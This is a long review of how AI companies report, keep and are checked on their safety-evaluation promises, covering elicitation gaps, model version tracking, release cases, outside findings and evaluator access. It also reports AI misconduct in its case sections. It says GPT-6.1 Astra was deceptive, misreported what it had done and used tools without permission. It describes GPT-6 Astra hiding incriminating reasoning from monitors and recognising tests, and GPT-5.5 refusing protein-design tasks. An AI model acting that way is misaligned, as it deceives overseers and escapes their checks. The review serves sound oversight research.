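Missing details about elicitation are the most serious gap for judging whether an evaluation followed its protocol. A company may have promised in its framework to draw out a model's full ability, but readers cannot tell whether it did without knowing the prompts, tools and number of tries. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies worried about misuse or trade secrets show the full details to a third party, who could then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

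The study covers only three reports and excludes red-teaming and uplift trials. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The paper gives no figure, such as a kappa, for how often the two analysts agreed before they met. The researchers accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

### Reports on 2026 models

No published study appears to have scored a report on a 2026 model against STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed, but nobody has measured whether the trend continued.

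The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence it had collected up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai an F. These grades are hard to use as evidence about reporting because they combine how well a company tests with how much it discloses. Each expert also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a specific omission, such as a missing sample size, affected a grade.

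Some recent reports are much fuller than those of spring 2025. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and published the dates of its access (2 to 9 April 2026), the number of runs, the refusal rates and, for many of the tests, expert scores. The model scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken it. SecureBio also reported that the model refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that it was difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining runs. However, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and identified them only as 1 and 2, so readers cannot match either one to the model that OpenAI released.

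### Whether the results support the conclusions

A company can publish detailed results without explaining why they show that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did this. The companies claimed that their models lacked certain dangerous abilities but published high scores on tests of those abilities. They rarely explained why a high score was compatible with safety, or what score would have changed their minds.

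OpenAI judged that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It reported four biology tests. By its own account, scores on one were approaching the maximum, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests led to that conclusion. For three simulated computer networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Stein-Perlman considered Google DeepMind's results on hacking low enough to suggest safety, but the company did not say what its thresholds were.

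One of the examples comes close to a failure to follow protocol. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one of its biology benchmarks was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it cited the models' scores on that benchmark as below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgement. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, but it did not give one.

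Stein-Perlman added that companies often elicit their models' abilities poorly and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters.

The strongest argument for leaving details out of evaluation reports is that full disclosure would help attackers, who could use a sample question about weaponizing a pathogen or a list of the prompts that worked best. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight companies and accepted that this explains some of the omissions. They doubted that it explains all of them, since companies also leave out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores or who carried out the red-teaming.

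Their main example is a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. That would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The threshold could make sense on another scale, but the report did not give the scale, even though publishing it would have been of little use to a terrorist.

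Secrecy also doesn't explain all the low STREAM scores. Reed and colleagues gave credit for an item if a company explained that it was too sensitive to publish and a third party vouched for it. No company could have known in spring 2025 that this would earn credit, but any of them could have asked a third party to vouch for its tests.

Ho and Berg offer another reply. They argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous, because making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, which written questions barely test. They thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the danger. A company may therefore reasonably believe that a high-scoring model is safe, but it needs to give its reasons, which must come from outside the benchmark.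 Neither reply meets Stein-Perlman's basic request that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

Part of the argument is now out of date because the companies' claims have changed. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company that assumes its model is dangerous needs evidence that its safeguards work, rather than a test showing that the model is harmless. Capability tests run with the safeguards off do not provide that evidence. SecureBio could not conclude how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, because its evaluators had worked without the model's safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous content.

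### From the tested model to the one in use

To know whether a report applies to the model they are using, readers need what researchers call a chain of custody, a term from the handling of evidence in criminal cases. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers the public documentation of seven developers and six companies that host models for others. None of the 13 documented a full chain, which has three parts:

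- The evaluation report names the exact version that the evaluators tested.
- The API, the interface through which outside software uses the model, shows which version is answering.
- The provider explains which changes in behavior will lead it to test again or to narrow its earlier safety claims.

The researchers also probed some systems directly and found that behavior could vary by hosting service, by the language of the request and over time. Without a chain of custody, they could not tell what had caused the differences or whether the original safety results still applied.

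Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in August 2026 when they examined nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers gave their models dated or numbered names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the tested version in a form that users could call. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the report.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not specify which dated API versions, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic was more specific about Claude Opus 4.7, stating that it had run its evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the scores for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate a model's ability, but it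 means that not every score describes the released model.

The same name can also refer to different models over time. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. The same model can also behave differently on different services. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's API does not.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define the missing property formally. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the system that a user reaches through the name *i* in circumstances *c*, such as a given date, region and account type. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same system for every *c* in *C*. A safety claim about *i* can be reused across *C* only if the name is stable there and the system can still be identified. Otherwise, the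 claim may be true of the system the evaluators tested, but nobody can tell which system that was.

OpenAI's API returns a code for the configuration behind each answer. One study recorded these codes in 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with fixed dates, met the study's standard for stability. A new code does not necessarily mean that the model behaves differently, since routine changes to servers or software can also alter the configuration, but outsiders cannot tell which changes matter.

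Better links are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed model with a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the model's contents and changes if they change. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the model is the same, provided the host reports it honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest cryptographic proof from inside the provider's systems and regular outside tests that detect changes in behavior. The outside tests may face legal obstacles, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

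None of this is evidence that a company has replaced a tested model with an untested one. Companies may keep complete internal records, and Abraham and Bucknall state that their scores cover only what outsiders can see. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author then audited the evidence for them.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM concentrates on the test itself, while *Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues, focuses more on the circumstances around it. The researchers reviewed 25 papers and interviewed ten experts to decide what an evaluation report should contain. They settled on six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, what access and resources they have, how the process protects its integrity, and who reviews the work. Integrity includes how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. For all six features, auditors should justify their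 choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

The researchers then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a feature, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. Average scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 reports had no information on access and resources, and 17 had none on integrity.

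Outside evaluators did no better than developers on integrity. All seven reports in the sample by Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. Practice also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

The scoring rules can give a high score to the report of a weak test. For example, an auditor who had no outside review would receive the full 2 points for review if they disclosed and justified its absence.

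Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, come closest to asking for the records a fidelity rater needs. They drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorted them by evaluation stage. Before a run, evaluators should register the design and set out the protocol. During the run, they should keep logs and record any adaptations and differences between runs. A reader with both sets of records could compare the plan with what happened.

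The framework's online platform collects only some of this information. It gathers results automatically from public sources because earlier schemes that relied on evaluators to fill in forms were not widely adopted. Those sources seldom include plans made before a run, so the researchers leave such plans to separate registries. A card on the platform can therefore look complete without showing whether the evaluators followed their protocol.

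The platform shows how little most evaluators publish about their settings. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and most of the results come from general benchmarks rather than safety tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Contributors may have introduced some of these gaps when they copied results into the database.

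Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different test settings could explain much of the disagreement, but so many settings are unreported that it is often impossible to tell.

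## Release records: whether promised tests were run and findings acted on

Outsiders can check some promises in a safety framework without seeing the tests. If a company promises to assess a model before release, or to hold it back if it scores above a certain level, outsiders can compare that promise with what the company released and when. Watchdog groups and journalists have made most of these comparisons. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, tracks how AI companies change or break their safety policies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes several of the nonprofit's cases.

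### Google's updated Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode that makes Google's Gemini models better at hard problems. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro. Google held Deep Think back for more safety testing when it launched that model in November 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

Google released an updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026 without safety results. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, nearly double the earlier Deep Think's 45.1%. Gallagher compares the new score with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that model was running without Deep Think.

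The policy in force was version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which commits Google to assess the risks when it first releases a new frontier model, and again for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. On follow-up, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), Google's corrected position was that the framework did not require new tests for this update, but the company had run some anyway.

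A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Nearly doubling a reasoning score seems to be a material increase in performance, and Google's framework lists reasoning among the abilities Google measures when deciding whether a new assessment is needed. Google still has a reasonable defense, because the framework allows it to rely on an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", and a high score on abstract puzzles does not mean that a model is better at helping someone build a weapon. Google also sets its alert thresholds below the danger level, to leave a margin for progress between assessments.

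Whether Google broke its promise depends on what the additional evaluations covered. Google committed to conducting a risk assessment, but this passage does not require the company to publish it. Anthropic's policy went further by committing the company to release summaries of its capability and safeguards reports whenever it deployed a model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For Deep Think, the only evidence available to outsiders that the additional tests took place is a spokesperson's statement, and the first answer did not mention them.

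The later results suggest that the update did little harm. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, the model reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. The card gives few details of these tests. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says this version makes clearer when and how Google reassesses new model versions.

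### Disputed thresholds at OpenAI and xAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful aims) for any such model. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, so it could not reliably check whether the exemption it was relying on applied. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

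The xAI case is less open to interpretation because the promise included a numerical threshold. In a framework published in August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

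xAI had run the test and published the result, so the dispute is only about how it used that result. Its explanation would be more convincing if the framework had exempted coding models in advance. Otherwise, a company can find a reason to exempt any model that fails.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time and so passed. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be slightly above the limit. Developers who set a threshold like this one should specify how many questions the test will use, and whether the score itself or the top of its margin of error must fall below the limit.

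### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some would have less than a week with o3 before its planned release. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final models. OpenAI had promised to test versions given extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, but had done so only to a limited extent and with an older model.

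OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it released. It also said that there was no agreed recipe for the extra training and that it was confident in its methods.

OpenAI's framework set no minimum testing time, so a short test did not break it. Automation can speed up a test with a fixed set of questions without weakening it, but it helps less when people need time to discover what a model can do. The reported failure to do the extra training is more serious than the short testing time because OpenAI had promised the training. Outsiders could not check whether the earlier checkpoints really were so similar to the final models.

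OpenAI revised its framework the same month. The new version relied more on automated evaluations that could keep up with frequent releases, and had experts examine some models in more depth. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's later record was mixed. In July 2025 it delayed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. According to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*, chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas. For GPT-5, released that August, the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI ran the final rounds of safety evaluations on the version it released. This addressed the complaint about checkpoints, at least for that model. But testing periods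 could still be short in 2026, when SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5.

### Anthropic's policy changes and disclosed lapses

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic dropped the central promise of earlier versions, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

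Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since finding a dangerous ability could force a costly slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments as a result. His account is still useful evidence about how far to trust the tests, because he had inside knowledge and little to gain from the admission. It also means that a strict framework can give staff a motive to test less thoroughly.

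A company that drops a commitment before it applies hasn't broken it and can fully comply with the weaker protocol that remains, so anyone measuring fidelity has to use the version in force at the time of the test. They also have to know which document to measure against. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor could find that Anthropic had fully complied with the Frontier Compliance Framework without learning whether it had followed the Responsible Scaling Policy.

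Anthropic also disclosed three main lapses in an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to provisional tests. In some evaluations, they had failed to use well-known ways of improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

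The three days probably made no difference, but the missing elicitation techniques could have mattered much more. A better prompt may not change the conclusion if a model fails a test by a wide margin, but it could if the model scores near the threshold. A list of lapses is therefore most useful when it gives the margin for each affected test.

Anthropic revised the policy at the same time, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company would have easily met the new deadline, so anyone who later checked the test dates against the new policy would find no lapse.

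### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety tests. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation on 28 September (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*), and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

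Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain also said it was more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

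OpenAI had recently tightened its rules. In July, its models were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after test containment failed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. Earlier that month, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

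OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that alignment tests can also stop a public release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI followed a fixed protocol, because Jain compared the model with its predecessor but did not say what standard it had to meet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model missed a threshold set in advance or managers weighed the results and decided against releasing it.

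OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its system card raised concerns. The news site Transformer reported that the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It was also unusually good at recognizing evaluations, so it may have behaved well only because it detected the test. A good alignment score is therefore harder to trust than a bad one, because a model might hide its deception during a test but has less reason to fake deception that could stop its release.

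### Whether companies respond to outside findings

A company could run every test it promised and still ignore what outsiders found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looks for public evidence of how companies and policymakers responded to such findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed them down.

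| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of 1,120 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | |
| Of these, no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 | 86.0% of 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

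A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard of a kind that the developers' own frameworks recognize. This standard is sensible because it does not hold companies to dangers that only their critics worry about. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to choose findings that suited a conclusion.

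To count, a company's response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A general statement about improving safety would not count, nor would a real fix that the company announced without mentioning the evaluators.

Some of this coding requires judgment. Two people might easily agree on whether a company credited an evaluator but disagree about whether a new filter was a proportionate response to a serious flaw. The findings are also not independent. Reports averaged about 2.5 findings each, so a company that ignored one report could account for several of the 154.

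The study's biggest weakness is that companies may fix problems without saying so, and there is good reason to think they do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in its pilot assessments inside companies, METR shared its full findings with the developer before publication. A developer could then fix a problem before anyone else heard of it. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra credits some of the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) to a program of internal and external testing and repair. A general acknowledgment like this would not meet the study's definition, even if each repair began with an outsider's report.

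Nobody knows how many of the 154 findings led to a silent fix, but it is possible to calculate how much difference such fixes would make:

| Share of the 154 that companies silently fixed | Findings still without a fix | Share of the 179 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 | 86% |
| A quarter (about 39) | 115 | 64% |
| Half (77) | 77 | 43% |
| Nine-tenths (about 139) | 15 | 8% |

Even if companies had fixed half of these 154 problems without documenting it in the way the study required, more than two-fifths of the significant findings would remain unfixed. The share would fall below 10% only if companies had fixed at least 137 of them (89%) without such documentation. That seems unlikely, but the study cannot rule it out.

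Other errors could go in either direction. A company may have had a good reason to do nothing, such as having already withdrawn the model, and some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked. The study also probably misses some of the best outcomes, because if a government institute finds a flaw in an unreleased model and the developer fixes it, the institute may never publish the finding.

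Researchers could learn more by repeating the original tests on later versions of the models. If an attack that once worked now fails, the company may have fixed the flaw, whether or not it credited anyone. They would face the usual difficulties of replication and would struggle to test models that companies had since withdrawn.

The 86% is therefore best read as a measure of public accountability. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify. The figure does not measure the share of dangerous flaws that companies left in place, or how often they broke their frameworks, which may not require them to respond to outside findings.

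The policy figures have a similar limitation, since officials may act on a finding without citing it. But binding action, such as a formal order, is harder to take in secret, so missing records probably have less effect on the count of one binding action. The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

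### Why the known cases give no rate

The individual cases came to light because someone compared a release with a promise, an insider talked to a journalist, or a company disclosed its own lapse. They show that certain failures happen, but not how often. A company that missed two of its 20 promised tests and published both lapses would look worse in the public record than one that missed ten of 20 and published none.

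Lapses are also easier to find when a promise is as precise as xAI's 50% limit, and companies that publish more results open themselves to more criticism. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the missing Deep Think report, warned of bad incentives if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that publish nothing do not.

Good decisions can also go unreported. After the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed it. Other companies may have delayed or abandoned models for safety reasons without disclosing it, so a list of known cases could make the industry look better or worse than it is.

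A full count of releases avoids some of these problems. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine (1.1% of all the models) had one available by launch. These figures measure how often companies published results. The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, and releasing a model untested broke no promise if the company had never promised to test it.

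To calculate how often companies break their testing promises, researchers would need a list of every release in a given period, the commitments that applied to each one, and records of the tests that staff ran. Outsiders can compile the first two from public sources. The test records are mostly kept inside the companies, although signatories to the European Code of Practice have to record instances in which they did not adhere to their frameworks. If regulators or auditors could examine companies' records for a random sample of releases, they could estimate how often companies skip promised tests, including companies nobody had thought to investigate.

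## Evaluators' accounts of their access, time and freedom to publish

Some evaluators outside the AI companies have described which models a company let them test, how long they had, and what the company could remove from their reports. They know these conditions first-hand, but they depend on the companies for future access, which gives them a reason to play down bad conditions. They may also want deeper access, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how much the present limits matter. They are therefore more convincing when they admit weaknesses in their own work than when they ask for more access.

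### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves much of that word's meaning open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels to make it more concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). These levels are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels for audits.

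| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can do with the model | Query it, including checkpoints and versions without refusal training; read its reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | Also train it further on their own data, change how it picks its words, and see the probability of each word | Also view and alter its internal workings, and test the safety filters separately |
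| What the company tells them | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, safeguards, and brief statements about internal test results | Also the settings used in deployment and a detailed description of internal test methods | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
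| Matching term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Access to word probabilities at AL2 can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. If a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question 20% of the time, an evaluator who asks the question 25 times gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), or 8 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 20% from a single query. The reduction is smaller if the model reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on reasoning that varies from run to run.

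At AL3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is performing below its ability. Researchers have used such methods on models with public weights and found harmful abilities that ordinary prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model. They think companies could already provide AL2 without serious security risks.

The researchers matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they accept that others could interpret it differently. They are stricter than the Code about time, because they treat 20 business days as a requirement and the Code gives it as an example. They relied on public information, so some companies may have given more access than the researchers could see.

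### Conditions of testing before release

Much of the testing in 2025 did not even meet AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which included six weekdays.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic red-teaming. They usually don't have time to design a new test, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. A fidelity score wouldn't reflect this lack of time. Evaluators who planned five days of testing because the company offered five, and who completed the plan, would have 100% adherence.

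A drawback of more time before release is that the company may keep changing the model during those 20 days. Evaluators could reduce this problem by starting on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final one. This only helps readers if the report identifies both versions.

Evaluators also need a version of the model that will attempt the tasks. AL1 includes a version without refusal training, which might have avoided the refusals that disrupted SecureBio's protein-design tests of GPT-5.5. Apollo had a different problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo warned that this may have been because it recognized that it was being tested.

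Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that this problem calls for deeper access, including white-box access of the kind at AL3. An evaluator who can examine a model's internal workings may be able to tell whether it has recognized a test, even if its answer never mentions this. That is a good reason to try the method, but it does not establish that the method would work on the newest models.

Government institutes have sometimes had better conditions for testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. With this information, testers can aim at likely weak points instead of having to find them by trial and error.

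Companies sometimes give evaluators a statement instead of data. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report this assurance but could not check it without the results.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The evaluation nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators wrote this standard for their own field.

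AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive relevant information about the system prompt, the training, the company's own test results and known vulnerabilities. If users will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to as well.

Its other conditions concern the evaluator's independence. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One question in the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

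There appears to be no public list of organizations that have adopted AEF-1. METR has published completed checklists for at least two of its 2026 reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses the standard to study twelve evaluation projects run by others. The contracts were confidential, so the researchers had to judge access and independence from public documents. They also found that AEF-1 fitted some projects poorly, because the Forum had designed it for evaluations of developers' systems.

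The most detailed criticism is in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which describes the Forum as too close to the AI industry. The employment question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" a month after leaving the company, or while waiting for a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

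The checklist for METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one person who worked on the assessment was discussing a job with the company. The answer was accurate, and METR seems to have disclosed the discussions, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own section on disclosures. The checklist for an earlier METR report on four companies did not mention that a contributor had recently left one of them, OpenAI.

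AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any stake the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and its competitor OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026.

These cases show that an evaluator can meet every condition on the checklist and still have ties that a reader would want to know about, though none shows that a conflict of interest changed a result. The Forum could fix the employment question by asking about the past few years and about job offers. Bak-Coleman's other objection, that companies can influence an evaluator through the prospect of future access, is harder to address. Disclosure makes this pressure visible, but the pressure remains as long as companies choose their own evaluators.

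The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) proposes conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people had signed it when it was published. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work. It also calls for them to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

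### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has been unusually open about the terms it works under. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, published on 19 May. The exercise was not tied to any product launch, so METR had no release date to meet.

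The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish its evaluation.

The companies could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. Any of them could also have left the project without public notice at any time before approving non-public material for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

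METR's report opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, so readers who cannot see what was removed have to trust that judgment.

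METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. That need was part of the reason for the silent exit option, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its conclusions. These admissions are credible because they make METR's report look weaker. Other evaluators who depend on the same companies may make similar choices without disclosing them.

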